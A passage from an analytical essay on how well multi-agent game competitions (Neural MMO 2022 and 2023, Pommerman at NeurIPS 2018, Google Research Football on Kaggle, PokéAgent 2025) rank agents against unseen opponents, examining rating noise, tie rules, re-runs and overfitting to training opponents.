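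The PvE ladder had two stages. In Stage 1, entries played scripted teams whose code was public. To advance, an entry had to win at least four of its ten matches, a Top 1 Ratio of 0.4. An entry exactly as strong as the scripted teams would pass only about once in 420 attempts. One that won 30% of its matches in the long run would pass 35% of the time, so the threshold kept out weak entries but was less reliable for middling ones.

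The opponents in stage 2 came in three styles, which the organisers trained one from another:

- They first rewarded a policy for basic skills such as attacking, gathering and escaping the fog. The result, "reckless", fought well but cooperated badly.
- They trained that policy further with an additional reward and got "ruthless", which was just as hostile and worked as a team.
- They also went back to the first policy and added penalties, which produced "coward". It avoided dangerous fights and never struck first at a more capable rival.

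The three styles offer more variety than a single trained opponent. But they all descend from one policy, so they probably share more habits than three entries from unrelated teams would.

In stage 1, 22 participants reached a ratio of 1.0, but only 3 did in stage 2. At IJCAI, the counts for these stages were 21 and 9. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower stage 2 count in 2022 to the more complex game, but the built-in opponents had also changed. The stage 2 opponents in 2022 pooled all their members' observations, which only the stage 3 opponents had done at IJCAI.

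Liu and colleagues also say that only these three participants outmatched the built-in teams. That standard is too strict, because a much stronger policy can still lose one match in ten.

### Who kept their rank in 2022

An entrant called "realikun" came first in all the tracks. According to Liu and colleagues, the other two of the top three in PvE stage 1 also had stable rankings, while most other participants' rankings changed between tracks. They give "Vanilla" as an example of a policy that generalised badly, since it did well in stage 1 but poorly in both stage 2 and PvP.

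Some of this movement was bound to happen, because 22 participants had tied on ten wins out of ten in stage 1.

The table uses individual results on AIcrowd to show which submissions changed rank and why. It compares *Submission #201816* by realikun, *Submission #200295* by hyx, *Submission #198880* by yang970901, *Submission #199331* by hui and *Submission #197092* by karolisram. Points are averages per match, over ten matches in each PvE stage and about 1,100 in the eighth weekly PvP run.

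| Entrant | Stage 1 wins | Stage 1 points | Stage 2 wins | Stage 2 points | PvP points, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| realikun | 10 | 59.00 | 6 | 13.05 | 19.84 |
| hyx | 9 | 16.05 | 0 | 2.35 | 1.44 |
| yang970901 | 8 | 12.35 | 1 | 4.10 | 4.08 |
| hui | 8 | 9.65 | 1 | 5.10 | 5.16 |
| karolisram | 0 | 2.75 | – | – | 0.41 |

The best and worst entries in stage 1 were also the best and worst in PvP, but the three in between finished PvP in the reverse of their stage 1 order. The four entries that played in stage 2 finished in the same order on stage 2 points as in PvP.

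The entry by hyx fell furthest. Against the scripted teams it defeated about 25 agents per match and survived for 838 steps on average, but in the eighth PvP week it defeated about 3 and survived for 307. It may have learned tactics that only work against those scripts, or it may have fought aggressively in a way that any competent team could exploit. Either way, ten matches against the trained opponents had already exposed the weakness.

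The table covers only five of the 1,651 submissions, and they were not chosen at random, so it can only illustrate the pattern. The one-point gap between hui and yang970901 in stage 2 could easily be luck over ten matches. Still, the table is consistent with what Liu and colleagues say about Vanilla and with the IJCAI result that the hardest PvE stage matched PvP best.

### The same entry in a changing field

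The organisers ran about 100 PvP matches per entry each day to give entrants quick feedback, and about 1,000 once a week for a more accurate ranking. They again rated the entries with TrueSkill.

The weekly runs gave more precise ratings. The uncertainty on karolisram's rating was about 27 points after 112 matches in a daily run, and about 4 after 1,098 matches in the eighth week. But ten times as many matches should cut the uncertainty by a factor of about three, not six. The two kinds of run presumably used different rating settings, so comparing a daily rating with a weekly one would be unwise.

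Even over many matches, though, an entry's score depends on its opponents. The organisers replayed karolisram's entry in every weekly run. It averaged 3.26 points per match in the second week, 1.09 in the third and 0.41 in the eighth, a fall of almost 90% for an unchanged policy. Most of the fall came early, presumably as others replaced their first attempts with working entries. (This entry had won none of its stage 1 matches, so the PvP field was not limited to stage 2 participants, contrary to what Liu and colleagues say.) By comparison, yang970901's entry stayed between 3.9 and 4.7 points from the fourth week to the eighth.

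The opponents changed again in the final. After a first round of about 2,000 matches per entry, the best sixteen entries advanced to another round, in which hui's entry played 10,171 matches. Its average score dropped from 3.94 points to 1.18, and its survival points fell from 3.44, well above the average of 2, to 0.95, well below it. The entry did well against the whole field but poorly against the other finalists, and it played so many matches in both rounds that luck can hardly explain the gap.

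Even the winner's results varied widely with the opposition. In a daily run of 110 matches on 25 October, realikun's entry averaged 31.0 points and nearly always outlived every other team. In the eighth weekly run, the same entry averaged 19.8 points, only 3.5 of them from survival. More aggressive rivals may have arrived, or the two runs may have drawn on different sets of entries.

Liu and colleagues' explanation of realikun's success also depends on the other entrants. They suggest that most participants expected the 10 points for surviving longest to decide matches, so their agents avoided fights and were badly prepared when fighting became unavoidable. The realikun agents fought throughout and grew strong enough to beat the others at the end. Fighting was also worth more points than many entrants seem to have realised, because a team that lands 21 final blows gets more than 10 points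 from those alone.

If this is right, realikun won partly because it played aggressively against cautious opponents. Coming first against scripts, trained teams and live rivals is still good evidence of robustness, and much better evidence than coming first against only one of these groups. It does not show how the policy would have done against equally aggressive teams.

An earlier entry by realikun, AIcrowd's *Submission #198877*, won all ten matches in each PvE stage and averaged 10.4 points in the fourth week of PvP. The later entry won only six of ten matches in stage 2 but averaged almost twice as many points in the eighth week of PvP, against a field that had probably become harder. A developer choosing between them by stage 2 win ratio would have kept the older one. Two equally good entries would differ by this much in stage 2 about 9% of the time, so the later policy may not have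 been worse against the trained opponents, but its stage 2 result did not reflect its improvement in PvP.

### Scripted and imitation-learning entries

Most participants used reinforcement learning. A few wrote scripts, which were quick to develop and did well early on but fell behind by the end. Liu and colleagues add that the scripts were too closely adapted to the opponents in the two PvE stages.

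This is plausible, since anybody could download the stage 1 opponents and adjust a script until it beat them. However, the scripted entries falling behind is weak evidence for it, because the learned entries also kept improving. One could separate the two explanations by checking whether scripted entries lost more places between PvE and PvP than learned entries of the same PvE strength, but Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

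One entry that used imitation learning finished fifth in PvP. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded games, so the policy can learn without playing any matches. The organisers had encouraged this approach with a $1,000 prize announced on AIcrowd, a set of 1,000 recorded games and a baseline to start from. The recordings came from a reinforcement-learning policy because the organisers had no human games.

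Fifth place suggests that a policy can do well against unseen opponents without having trained against live opponents itself. But the policy it copied had presumably trained against them, and Liu and colleagues note that the quality of the recordings limits what an imitator can achieve. A single entry is also too little evidence to rank imitation against the other methods.

### 2023: playing against copies of oneself

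The 2023 contest used a rewritten version of the game. Agents no longer had the same goal in every match, and each received a task at the start, such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating other agents. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, report the percentage of tasks completed. Entrants trained on 1,297 tasks, and the organisers evaluated on 63, most of them hard. Only 2.1% of these overlapped with the training tasks in both the type of goal and its details.

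"PvE" also meant different things in the two years. In 2022 an entry controlled one team and the organisers' policies controlled the other fifteen. In 2023 the submitted policy controlled all 128 agents in the world, so it played only against copies of itself. This kind of evaluation is simple to run because it needs no built-in opponents or other entries. The organisers had reason to value simplicity, because they lost 90% of their promised computing and technical support and had to rewrite the evaluation during the contest.

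Nine policies that had done well in PvE then competed in the final, all in the same worlds. Each policy controlled 14 agents, and an untrained policy controlled the other two agents in each world. The organisers ran nine rounds of 200 episodes on 256 maps that they had withheld from the entrants.

| Team | PvE: tasks completed | PvP: tasks completed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeru (co-winner) | 17.09% | 25.21% | +8.12 |
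| Yao Feng (co-winner) | 16.56% | 24.88% | +8.32 |
| Saidinesh | 10.65% | 12.56% | +1.91 |
| Mori | 8.84% | 10.61% | +1.77 |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14% | 10.07% | +1.93 |
| Organisers' baseline | 5.98% | 6.39% | +0.41 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the gaps between scores differ. Takeru completed 2.9 times as many tasks as the baseline in PvE and 3.9 times as many in PvP. The claim in the paper's abstract that the top solution scored four times higher than the baseline therefore holds only for the PvP final.

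#### Why copies can be the harder opponents

Choe and colleagues point out that the PvE score can underestimate a strong policy, because strong opponents interfere with its tasks. In PvE, each agent shares the world with 127 copies of itself, and if the policy is good, these copies can kill the agent or reach the food and equipment first. In the final, each agent faced only 13 copies of itself, along with 112 agents from the other eight policies and the two untrained agents. The two winners therefore faced much weaker opponents on average in the final than in PvE.

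A toy model makes the effect easier to see. Suppose that policy $i$ has skill $s_i$, and that its completion rate falls in proportion to the average skill of the agents around it, with $k$ between 0 and 1 setting how much they interfere. Among copies the average skill is $s_i$ itself. In the final it is roughly the average over all the finalists, $\bar{s}$. The two completion rates are then

$$c_i^{\text{copies}} = (1-k)\,s_i, \qquad c_i^{\text{mixed}} = s_i - k\bar{s},$$

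and moving from copies to mixed company changes the rate by $k(s_i - \bar{s})$. Policies above the average gain and those below it lose. Yet the order stays the same in both settings, because both rates rise with $s_i$.

The table fits this model only in part. The two strongest gained most, as it predicts, but no score fell and even the baseline's rose a little, so something else must have raised the scores. The maps are one possibility, since PvE used only four map seeds and Takeru's developers had found that completion rates differed considerably between maps. Copies may also hinder one another more than different agents of equal strength would, because they pursue the same things at the same time.

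The model also affects how to interpret the stable ranking. If only overall strength matters, the order will stay the same whether or not anyone has tested for particular weaknesses. The order changes when a policy has trouble with a certain style of opponent, or when its agents do unusual harm to copies of themselves. For example, if a policy attacks everything it sees, its agents may ruin one another's tasks in PvE and miss the final, even though the same aggression would have worked well against other policies.

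#### How firm was the order?

Some of the gaps were small, including the 0.33 points between the two winners. Each policy had 14 agents in each of 1,800 episodes, or 25,200 attempts at a task. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.39 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The real uncertainty is probably larger still, because attempts in the same world affect one another. After an extended evaluation the organisers declared a tie, which seems right.

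In PvE, Mori and Jimyhzhu were also close, 0.70 points apart with a standard error of about 0.62. Another run could have reversed the order of either pair. The evidence is stronger that two teams were far ahead of the other three in both evaluations.

The organisers also retrained the five leading entries from scratch for eight hours each. Four kept their original ranks and matched or exceeded their original training performance. Mori's result did not quite reproduce, which the organisers attributed to sensitivity to the random seed. Mori's developer wrote that trying many seeds and keeping the best is a practical way to raise a score but does not improve the method. The retraining therefore supports the ranking of methods as well as of finished policies, with some doubt about fourth place.

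### Why the two years are hard to compare

Too much changed at once between 2022 and 2023 for the results to show that rankings had become more reliable, or that playing against copies predicts PvP better than playing against built-in teams does.

The 2023 table lists leading submissions, not all nine policies that played in the final, so a policy that came third in PvE and eighth in PvP would not appear in it. Liu and colleagues looked at ranks well below the leaders and found most of the movement there. In both years the very best entrants stayed at the top. The apparent disagreement could come largely from how far down the ranking each paper covers.

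In 2023 the organisers also narrowed the field by using PvE results to choose the finalists, so policies that did badly among copies of themselves never got to play against other entrants' policies. In 2022 even an entry with no stage 1 wins played PvP every week and could have moved up the rankings.

The tasks also affect how well rankings carry over. In 2023, an agent could complete some tasks, such as reaching a location or improving a skill, without beating anyone. A policy that was good at these tasks would do well against almost any opponents, so its rank would tend to hold. The 2022 score compared teams directly, so matchups between particular strategies had more chance to change the ranking.

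The 2023 entries were probably also more alike than those from 2022. Teams could train for at most the equivalent of eight hours on one A100 data-centre graphics chip, and the five listed teams all built on the organisers' baseline. Mori changed only the rewards and training settings. The 2022 entries included scripts, learned policies and imitators, whose weaknesses are likely to differ more.

In one respect, the 2023 final was a stricter test against unseen opponents than the 2022 competition. The baseline's default setup trained 128 agents in each of six environments, so a policy normally learned among copies of itself before the final placed it among eight other policies. In 2022, entrants saw daily and weekly results against one another for weeks and could revise their policies in response.

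A cleaner comparison would run every entry from one contest against copies of itself, against built-in teams and against the other entries, then correlate the full rankings. The 2022 entries would suit this better than nine selected finalists, and bowuaaa's *NeurIPS2022NMMO Submission Pool* already includes a script that runs matches between any sixteen entries in the pool.

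## Pommerman at NeurIPS 2018: a two-team knockout and its later re-run

Pommerman's organisers held a small free-for-all in June 2018 and a two-team event at NeurIPS that December. This older contest offers part of the cleaner comparison that Neural MMO lacks, because two entrants later played the finished programs against one another again.

### Bombs on a small board

Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, cut off from one another by wooden walls. On each turn an agent moves one square, stays put or lays a bomb. The bomb explodes ten turns later and destroys any wood and agents within reach along its row and column, including the agent that laid it. Broken walls sometimes reveal an extra bomb, a longer blast or the ability to kick bombs across the board. The last agent or team alive wins, and a game with survivors on both sides after 800 turns is a tie.

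In the free-for-all, every agent sees the whole board. In the team game, agents in opposite corners are partners, cannot communicate and see only the squares around them. (Resnick and colleagues give a window of five by five squares, while entrants' papers describe a larger one.)

An agent has 100 milliseconds to choose each move, and the organisers treat a late answer as staying put, which can be fatal next to a bomb. The limit also restricts planning, because four agents with six actions each can combine them in $6^4 = 1{,}296$ ways per turn. Checking every possibility until the agent's own bomb explodes would require examining about $10^{31}$ sequences.

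### The free-for-all in June

A team led by Yichen Gong won the June event with a program that combined hand-written rules with a search through possible moves. It finished first in 22 of its 35 matches (63%). The runner-up, Görög Márton, entered an improved version of SimpleAgent, the scripted player that comes with the game, and won 8 of 35 (23%).

Second place therefore went to an entry that won slightly less often than the chance rate of 25%, which is possible because games can end in ties. Resnick and colleagues report that a SimpleAgent playing three copies of itself wins only about 20% of the time, because many of those games have no winner.

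Each entrant's seven rivals can form exactly 35 trios, so the organisers may have played every possible line-up once. Eight entrants make only 70 line-ups of four, few enough to play in full, unlike those of a larger free-for-all such as Neural MMO's. Each line-up would still have had only one game on one random board, which is enough to separate an entrant with 22 wins from one with 8, but not to rank entrants a win or two apart.

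### The knockout in December

The team event had 25 participants and took place at the conference in Montreal on 8 December. Entrants had to submit by 21 November, and the published rules describe no weekly rounds between entrants like those in Neural MMO. Most opponents were therefore much closer to unseen than those in Neural MMO, although entrants could study the June winner's published method.

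Pommerman's *Rules and Submission* describes a double-elimination tournament, in which an entry is out after losing two matches. The first side to win two games wins the match. A crash counts as a loss, and the organisers replay ties. Osogami and Takahashi (2019), in *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios*, add that after a second tie, the sides played on a board whose walls close in, which forces a result.

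A knockout needs few matches. Each match produces one loss, and 24 of the 25 entries must lose twice, so the event takes 48 or 49 matches. Playing every pair once would take 300. Having fewer matches makes a live event practical but makes its results less repeatable.

Suppose one side wins a share $p$ of the games that have a winner, and that games are independent. It wins the match 2–0 with probability $p^2$. It can also win 2–1 by losing either the first or the second game, and each of these has probability $p^2(1-p)$. Altogether,

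$$P(\text{match}) = p^2 + 2p^2(1-p) = p^2(3-2p).$$

A side that wins 60% of decisive games therefore wins the match only 64.8% of the time. A side that wins 80% of them wins the match 89.6% of the time, so the format is fairly reliable when one side is much stronger. The 60% side would need a match of about 67 decisive games to win 95% of the time.

The second chance gives a strong entry only limited protection. An entry that wins 60% of decisive games against every rival is the best in the field, yet it has a 58% chance of losing at least two of its first five matches and being eliminated. The actual leaders were safer than this against weak teams, but the calculation is a fair guide to matches between strong teams.

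### A thousand matches per pair

HakozakiJunctions (hakozaki) finished first, followed by eisenach, dypm, navocado and skynet. Osogami and Takahashi built hakozaki and dypm, and Görög Márton built eisenach. Navocado and skynet were both trained by reinforcement learning.

For the re-run, Osogami and Takahashi ran 1,000 matches between each pair of the sealed programs that had played in the event. Each match was a single game, and ties were not replayed. The matches were split equally between the two possible starting arrangements. The table gives wins for the first-named team, then wins for the second, with ties in brackets.

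| Pair | Event | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| hakozaki – eisenach | 4–2 (1) | 490–139 (371) |
| hakozaki – dypm | never met | 279–221 (500) |
| hakozaki – navocado | 2–0 (2) | 694–3 (303) |
| hakozaki – skynet | 2–0 (0) | 845–7 (148) |
| eisenach – dypm | 4–1 (0) | 403–492 (105) |
| eisenach – navocado | never met | 866–85 (49) |
| eisenach – skynet | never met | 918–55 (27) |
| dypm – navocado | 2–1 (0) | 935–12 (53) |
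| dypm – skynet | never met | 969–0 (31) |
| navocado – skynet | 2–1 (5) | 198–50 (752) |

Four of the ten pairs of teams had not played each other in the event, including hakozaki, which came first, and dypm, which came third. Those two could be compared only indirectly, through their results against eisenach and navocado.

The re-run reversed only one result, eisenach's win over dypm. At the event eisenach won 4–1, which under a first-to-two rule means it won two matches, 2–0 and 2–1, and knocked dypm out. In the re-run dypm led 492 to 403. Two equally strong teams would produce a gap that large only about 0.3% of the time, so dypm was somewhat better under the re-run's conditions. Eisenach's win at the event is still not very surprising, because at the re-run's rates it would beat dypm in two successive first-to-two matches about 18% of the time.

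Osogami and Takahashi did not know what hardware the event had used, so their re-run may not have matched its conditions. They present their results as complementary to the event's rather than as a correction. They ran everything on one machine with eight Intel processors and warn that this may have been less favourable to the two learned teams. Hardware also matters for the other teams, since a program that searches until its time runs out will search further ahead on a faster machine.

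Another difference concerns dypm, which is written in Python and does not track how long its moves take. It sometimes exceeded the 100-millisecond limit in the event, and Osogami and Takahashi suggest that this may be why it lost a game to navocado. The re-run makes an explanation of this kind more likely, because at the rates measured there, dypm would lose a game in only about 2.5% of first-to-two matches against navocado.

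The re-run also favoured the people who ran it, with one of their teams keeping first place and the other overtaking its closest competitor. They could not have tuned the programs afterwards without departing from the event's public versions, which anyone can use to repeat the test. But they chose the machine, and an independent repetition on several machines would show how much of dypm's lead over eisenach depends on that choice.

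The re-run took about two weeks on a single machine. At that speed, 100 games between each of the 300 pairs in the full field would take about five weeks. An organiser could therefore hold a knockout for the audience and publish a more reliable ranking a month or so later.

### The best team depends on how ties count

Osogami and Takahashi also played each team against itself and included those games in their totals. The table leaves them out because they add equal numbers of wins and losses to a team's record and don't measure how it performs against its rivals. This leaves 4,000 matches for each team.

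| Team | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins minus losses | Share of decisive games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hakozaki | 2,308 | 370 | 1,322 | 1,938 | 86% |
| dypm | 2,617 | 694 | 689 | 1,923 | 79% |
| eisenach | 2,326 | 1,122 | 552 | 1,204 | 67% |
| navocado | 298 | 2,545 | 1,157 | −2,247 | 10% |
| skynet | 112 | 2,930 | 958 | −2,818 | 4% |

If only wins count, dypm is first by almost 300 wins and hakozaki, the event's winner, drops to third. If losses count against a team, hakozaki leads dypm by 15, but the standard error of that lead is about 62, so the two are effectively level. The gap of 18 wins between eisenach and hakozaki could also easily be due to chance.

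The event replayed ties, which comes close to counting only games with a winner, and hakozaki is clearly ahead by that measure. An entrant who knew the rule had little reason to worry about a tie. If only wins had been rewarded, hakozaki's style would have hurt its results, since a third of its matches had no winner.

This disagreement comes from how often each team beat the weak teams rather than drawing with them, not from a cycle in the head-to-head results. Hakozaki beat dypm, dypm beat eisenach, all three beat navocado, and navocado beat skynet. In 2,000 matches against the two learned teams, dypm won 1,904 and hakozaki 1,539, though each lost only about a dozen. Without the learned teams, hakozaki also leads on wins, with 769 to dypm's 713 and eisenach's 542.

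Loss rate is probably a better measure of robustness to unseen opponents than win rate, because a policy that wins many matches against weak teams may still lose often to others. By this measure, hakozaki did better than dypm and eisenach, losing 9% of its matches compared with their 17% and 28%. But whether to give more weight to losses or wins is a value judgement, and organisers should make it before they see the results.

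### Search and learning against strangers

The three leading teams all used tree search, working out the consequences of possible moves during the game. In the re-run they won 5,227 of their 6,000 matches against the two learned teams and lost 162. One plausible reason is that search relies on the rules of the game, which stay the same whoever is playing, while a learned policy can overfit to its training opponents.

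Search still needs some assumption about what opponents will do. The approach behind hakozaki and dypm makes a deliberately crude one:

1. The program considers the possible actions for the next turn only.
2. From each resulting board it plays out a single future of at least ten turns, long enough for any bomb to explode. In this future the other agents spread out and occupy many squares at once, which real opponents can't do.
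3. It estimates how much safe space it would still have, and makes similar estimates for its partner and for any opponents it can see.
4. It picks the action that leaves its own side much room and the opponents little.

The single future has no branches, so it takes little computation. It also does not depend on a model of any particular opponent, which should help against unfamiliar ones.

Osogami and Takahashi tested how pessimistic this future should be by varying how many turns dypm lets the other agents spread. Increasing this from zero to three raised dypm's win rate against a team of SimpleAgents from 92.6% to 99.7%. Against a version of dypm with no pessimism, the same change raised it from 36.9% to 77.8%. The scripted SimpleAgents were so weak that results against them showed little of this large improvement, much as the first PvE stage in Neural MMO could not separate the leading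 entries.

RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind skynet, describes an early experiment in which agents trained against SimpleAgent learned to win without laying bombs. When SimpleAgent laid a bomb and tried to step away, the learned agent moved towards the same square. The game sends both agents back when they collide, so SimpleAgent stayed beside its own bomb until it exploded. This worked very well against SimpleAgent, but the learned agents had stopped using bombs and were easy targets for other opponents.

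The team therefore trained skynet against other opponents, first ones that never moved and then ones that moved at random, avoided danger and laid no bombs. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) reports that the trained agent won about 70% of games against SimpleAgents but only about 10% against CautiousAgent, a version of SimpleAgent that lays a bomb only when it is certain to kill. Skynet had trained against neither, so overfitting to SimpleAgent does not explain the drop. Many of the games against CautiousAgent were ties, and a player that rarely endangers itself gives its opponents far fewer wins.

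The same laboratory entered a cautious team of this kind in the event, which finished seventh, two places below skynet. Evidently, a team that places higher in a knockout would not necessarily beat a lower-placed team most of the time.

Skynet also faced conditions at the competition that it had not trained for. Gao and colleagues say that the competition used the closing walls, while Osogami and Takahashi say that the walls were used only after repeated ties. Both accounts may fit skynet's games, since five of its eight against navocado were ties. If so, the result between the two best learned entries may have depended partly on a variant of the game that skynet had never practised.

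Navocado's training was more varied. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (Peng, Pang and colleagues, 2018) describes a population of eight learning agents and one scripted agent that played one another continually. Agents kept learning or dropped out according to their Elo ranking. Peng and colleagues say that the competition verified navocado's robustness against various opponents. It was the best of the learned entries, and in the re-run it won 80% of its decisive games against skynet, but only 100 of 3,000 matches against the three search teams. Its robustness did not extend to search agents, which were missing from its training population, though they were also much stronger.

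### Why 42% and 70% can mean the same thing

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, tested learned agents in both of Pommerman's modes. Learning the game is hard because untrained agents blow themselves up. On a typical starting board, an agent that lays a bomb and then moves at random has about a 40% chance of dying in the blast. They added a filter that removes moves leading to certain death, and trained one network for each mode against opponents that never moved. Without the filter, the networks won no games in five days of training.

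They then played 300 games in each mode against SimpleAgents, which do move and lay bombs:

| Mode | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned agent against three SimpleAgents | 125 | 41 | 134 | 42% |
| Two learned agents against two SimpleAgents | 210 | 17 | 73 | 70% |

The learned agents' higher win rate in the team game doesn't show that they were much better at it, because the chance rates differ. Without ties, the chance rate is 25% for four players and 50% for two teams. The agents won at 1.7 times the chance rate in the four-player game and 1.4 times in the team game. But these ratios aren't a fair comparison either, because a team can reach at most twice its chance rate, while a lone agent can reach four times.

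A simple model puts the two results on one scale. Give each SimpleAgent, or team of them, a strength of 1 and the learned side a strength of $s$, and suppose that each side's chance of winning a decisive game is its share of the total strength:

$$P_{\text{free-for-all}} = \frac{s}{s+3}, \qquad P_{\text{team}} = \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

The learned side won 48% of decisive games in the free-for-all and 74% in the team mode. These win rates give $s \approx 2.8$ and $s \approx 2.9$, so both are consistent with nearly the same advantage over SimpleAgent.

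The near match may be a coincidence. The free-for-all agent saw the whole board, while the team agents saw only part of it and had to avoid killing a partner. In the free-for-all, the three rivals may also eliminate one another and leave the learned agent with little to do. A fairer test of the formats would need to hold the view of the board constant. Even then, it would provide little evidence about how agents handle unseen opponents, because SimpleAgent was the only opponent in both formats.

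## Public ladders of two-sided matches: Google Research Football, PokéAgent and Generals.io

Pommerman's knockout ranked 25 entries with about 50 matches. A public ladder runs matches continuously for weeks or months and updates its ranking after each one. Entrants can join at any time, see their rank and upload a better version. They get far more matches than a knockout could offer, but the ladder's matchmaking determines their opponents, and rivals can study one another during the contest.

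### How a ladder works

Ladders differ in their details, but a typical one works like this:

1. An entrant uploads an agent. The platform plays a validation match, often against a copy of the same agent, to catch programs that crash or respond too slowly.
2. The agent receives a starting rating. On Pokémon Showdown, a website where people play Pokémon battles, a new account starts at 1000.
3. The platform finds an opponent with a similar rating and runs a match.
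4. The platform updates both ratings, usually with Elo, TrueSkill or a close relative.
5. The ladder repeats steps 3 and 4 until the closing date, when uploads stop.
6. The frozen entries keep playing for a while, and the ratings at the end of this period decide the final order.

Platforms pair players with similar ratings because close matches reveal more about relative skill. Under Elo, the information one match gives about the gap between two players is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the favourite's chance of winning. The product is 0.25 for equal players, 0.083 for players 400 points apart and 0.0098 for players 800 points apart. If Elo's assumptions hold, one match between equals therefore gives about as much information as 25 matches across an 800-point gap.

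The extra matches in step 6 matter most for late uploads. Suppose a new agent starts at 1000 but plays like a 1400, and always meets opponents whose ratings are accurate and equal to its own. With a step size of $K = 32$, it gains about 13 points per match at first and fewer as its rating rises, so it needs about 50 matches to get within 50 points of 1400.

Even then the rating never settles completely. Each match between equals moves it by $K/2$ in one direction or the other, while any error in the rating shrinks by only about 0.14% of $K$ per match. These two effects balance when the rating's standard deviation around its true value is roughly

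$$9.3\sqrt{K},$$

or 53 points for $K = 32$. A ladder can reduce this noise by using a smaller $K$, but newcomers then take longer to reach their proper place.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) gives a good example of this noise. The program played two runs of 75 best-of-three sets against people on Pokémon Showdown, each from a fresh account. In the first run it climbed from 1000 to 1492 and briefly entered the top 500, then dropped out again within ten sets. It had won 58.7% of its sets against a field averaging about 1320, which under Elo corresponds to a rating of

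$$1320 + 400\log_{10}\frac{0.587}{0.413} \approx 1381.$$

The account finished at 1376. Quoting its peak would have overstated the program's strength by more than 100 points. The developers sensibly report a range of 1350 to 1400 instead.

### Google Research Football on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, opened a ladder for Google Research Football in September 2020. Each agent controlled one footballer at a time, the one with the ball or the defender closest to it, and chose from 19 actions such as a short pass, a shot or a sprint. *Kaggle Google Football with Manchester City* (ringhilterra, 2020) describes the final rankings as Elo-style ratings from thousands of matches on Kaggle's servers. According to the entrant flyyufelix (2020), Kaggle waited seven days after the contest closed to let the ratings converge, then ranked each entrant by their best agent.

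Ranking entrants by their best agent rewards luck as well as skill. If an entrant uploads the same program five times and each copy's rating has a standard deviation of 53 points, the highest of the five ratings will on average be about 60 points too high. Kaggle's formula may have been less noisy than this, but flyyufelix found that similar versions of one learned agent were slow to converge to similar ratings. Adding a few fixed rules for defending made the ratings steadier, perhaps because the agent stopped losing avoidable matches to weak bots.

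#### The winner and the field

The contest drew 1,141 teams, about ten times as many as submitted to Neural MMO in 2022. WeKick, from Tencent AI Lab, won with a rating of 1785.8. Tencent Tech's *How Tencent's WeKick AI Dominated the Google Football Kaggle Competition* credits league training against opponents with several playing styles and a form of imitation learning called GAIL. In GAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the agent's play from recorded expert play, and the agent earns reward when that network classifies its play as expert.

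League training addresses a known weakness of self-play. In *TLeague*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2020) illustrate this weakness with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, each time forgetting how to beat what it beat before. In a league, the trainer keeps a pool of frozen earlier policies and draws the learner's opponent from it for each game. From time to time, the trainer adds a frozen copy of the learner to the pool.

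A team could place high without imitation. The team "liveinparis" finished sixth, and its published code, seungeunrho's *Google Research Football Competition*, uses self-play from scratch.

#### A rating for each kind of training opponent

The most useful account for judging robustness comes from flyyufelix, who finished lower but recorded the rating after each change of method:

| Stage | Opponents in training | Ladder rating |
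|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded matches | None | Just over 900 |
| Reinforcement learning | Built-in bot and public scripted bots | About 1050 |
| Self-play | Copies of itself | About 1150 |
| League training | Past versions and scripted bots | About 1250 |

After the second stage, the agent beat every publicly available bot by more than two goals on average, but its ladder rating only matched the best of theirs. flyyufelix suspected that the agent had overfitted by learning to exploit a weakness that only its training opponents had.

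Ladder matchmaking supports this explanation. Ladders pair entries with similar ratings, so if the agent beat public bots so easily and still stayed at 1050, it must have been losing to other entries near that rating. If a quarter of its opponents were public bots or close copies, and it beat those 90% of the time, it would have had to win only about 37% of its other matches to stay at the same rating. The agent therefore had a mean lead of two goals against known opponents but below-average results against unknown ones. Alternatively, its rating had not yet converged, though further training against the same bots did not raise it either.

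The later rises suggest that more varied opponents produce a more robust policy. But they come from one entrant, whose agent also had more training at each stage, so the effect of variety can't be separated from the effect of extra training. The league also had limited variety, because flyyufelix ran out of time to train new opponents and filled it mostly with past versions of the agent and public bots.

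#### What the recordings gave away

Entrants could download any number of recorded matches. flyyufelix collected more than 2,500 from top-ranked players and trained an agent to imitate the play in about 333 of them (a million frames). After two days of training, the agent was roughly as strong as the game's "hard" built-in bot. An earlier agent that learned from scratch had beaten the "easy" bot after 20 million steps but made no real progress against the other two built-in bots. Other participants told flyyufelix that a well-made agent trained only by imitation could score above 1300, which is higher than flyyufelix scored with all the later training stages.

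The recordings made it much easier to join in, but a leading agent was no longer an unseen opponent. An entrant could imitate its style, or train a copy of it to practise against.

Kaggle's Lux AI contests used the same mechanism for a game about gathering resources and managing units. Choe and colleagues note that the first season leaned heavily towards scripted entries, while the second introduced a new two-player game and made reinforcement learning a main focus. Comparing scripted and learned entries across the two seasons could have shown which coped better with unseen opponents, but Choe and colleagues knew of no full published analysis of the second. Google Research Football later got a permanent ladder on JIDI, a platform that GRF-MARL's *Online Ranking* recommends for testing agents against unseen opponents.

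### PokéAgent: learned policies, search and language models

The battling track of the PokéAgent Challenge at NeurIPS 2025 chose finalists with a ladder and then held a knockout with very long matches. In a Pokémon battle, two players pick moves at the same time, luck affects the results, and each player's team stays partly hidden until it appears in play. Players also bring their own teams, so a policy may meet an unfamiliar team as well as an unfamiliar player. The contest used two sets of rules named after generations of the game, Gen 1 OU and Gen 9 OU, and Gen 9 has many more possible positions.

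*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 teams across the battling track and a separate track for finishing a Pokémon game quickly. The other track had 22 teams with valid submissions, so the battling track probably had around 80 or more.

#### From the ladder to the final

From July to October, teams practised on a server that the organisers ran for programs only, playing about 75,000 battles. They could create as many usernames as they liked, which let them reset a bad rating or test a new method from a clean start. On 13 October the organisers reset the ladder and allowed each team one username. Participants played another 35,000 battles in the two weeks of qualifying.

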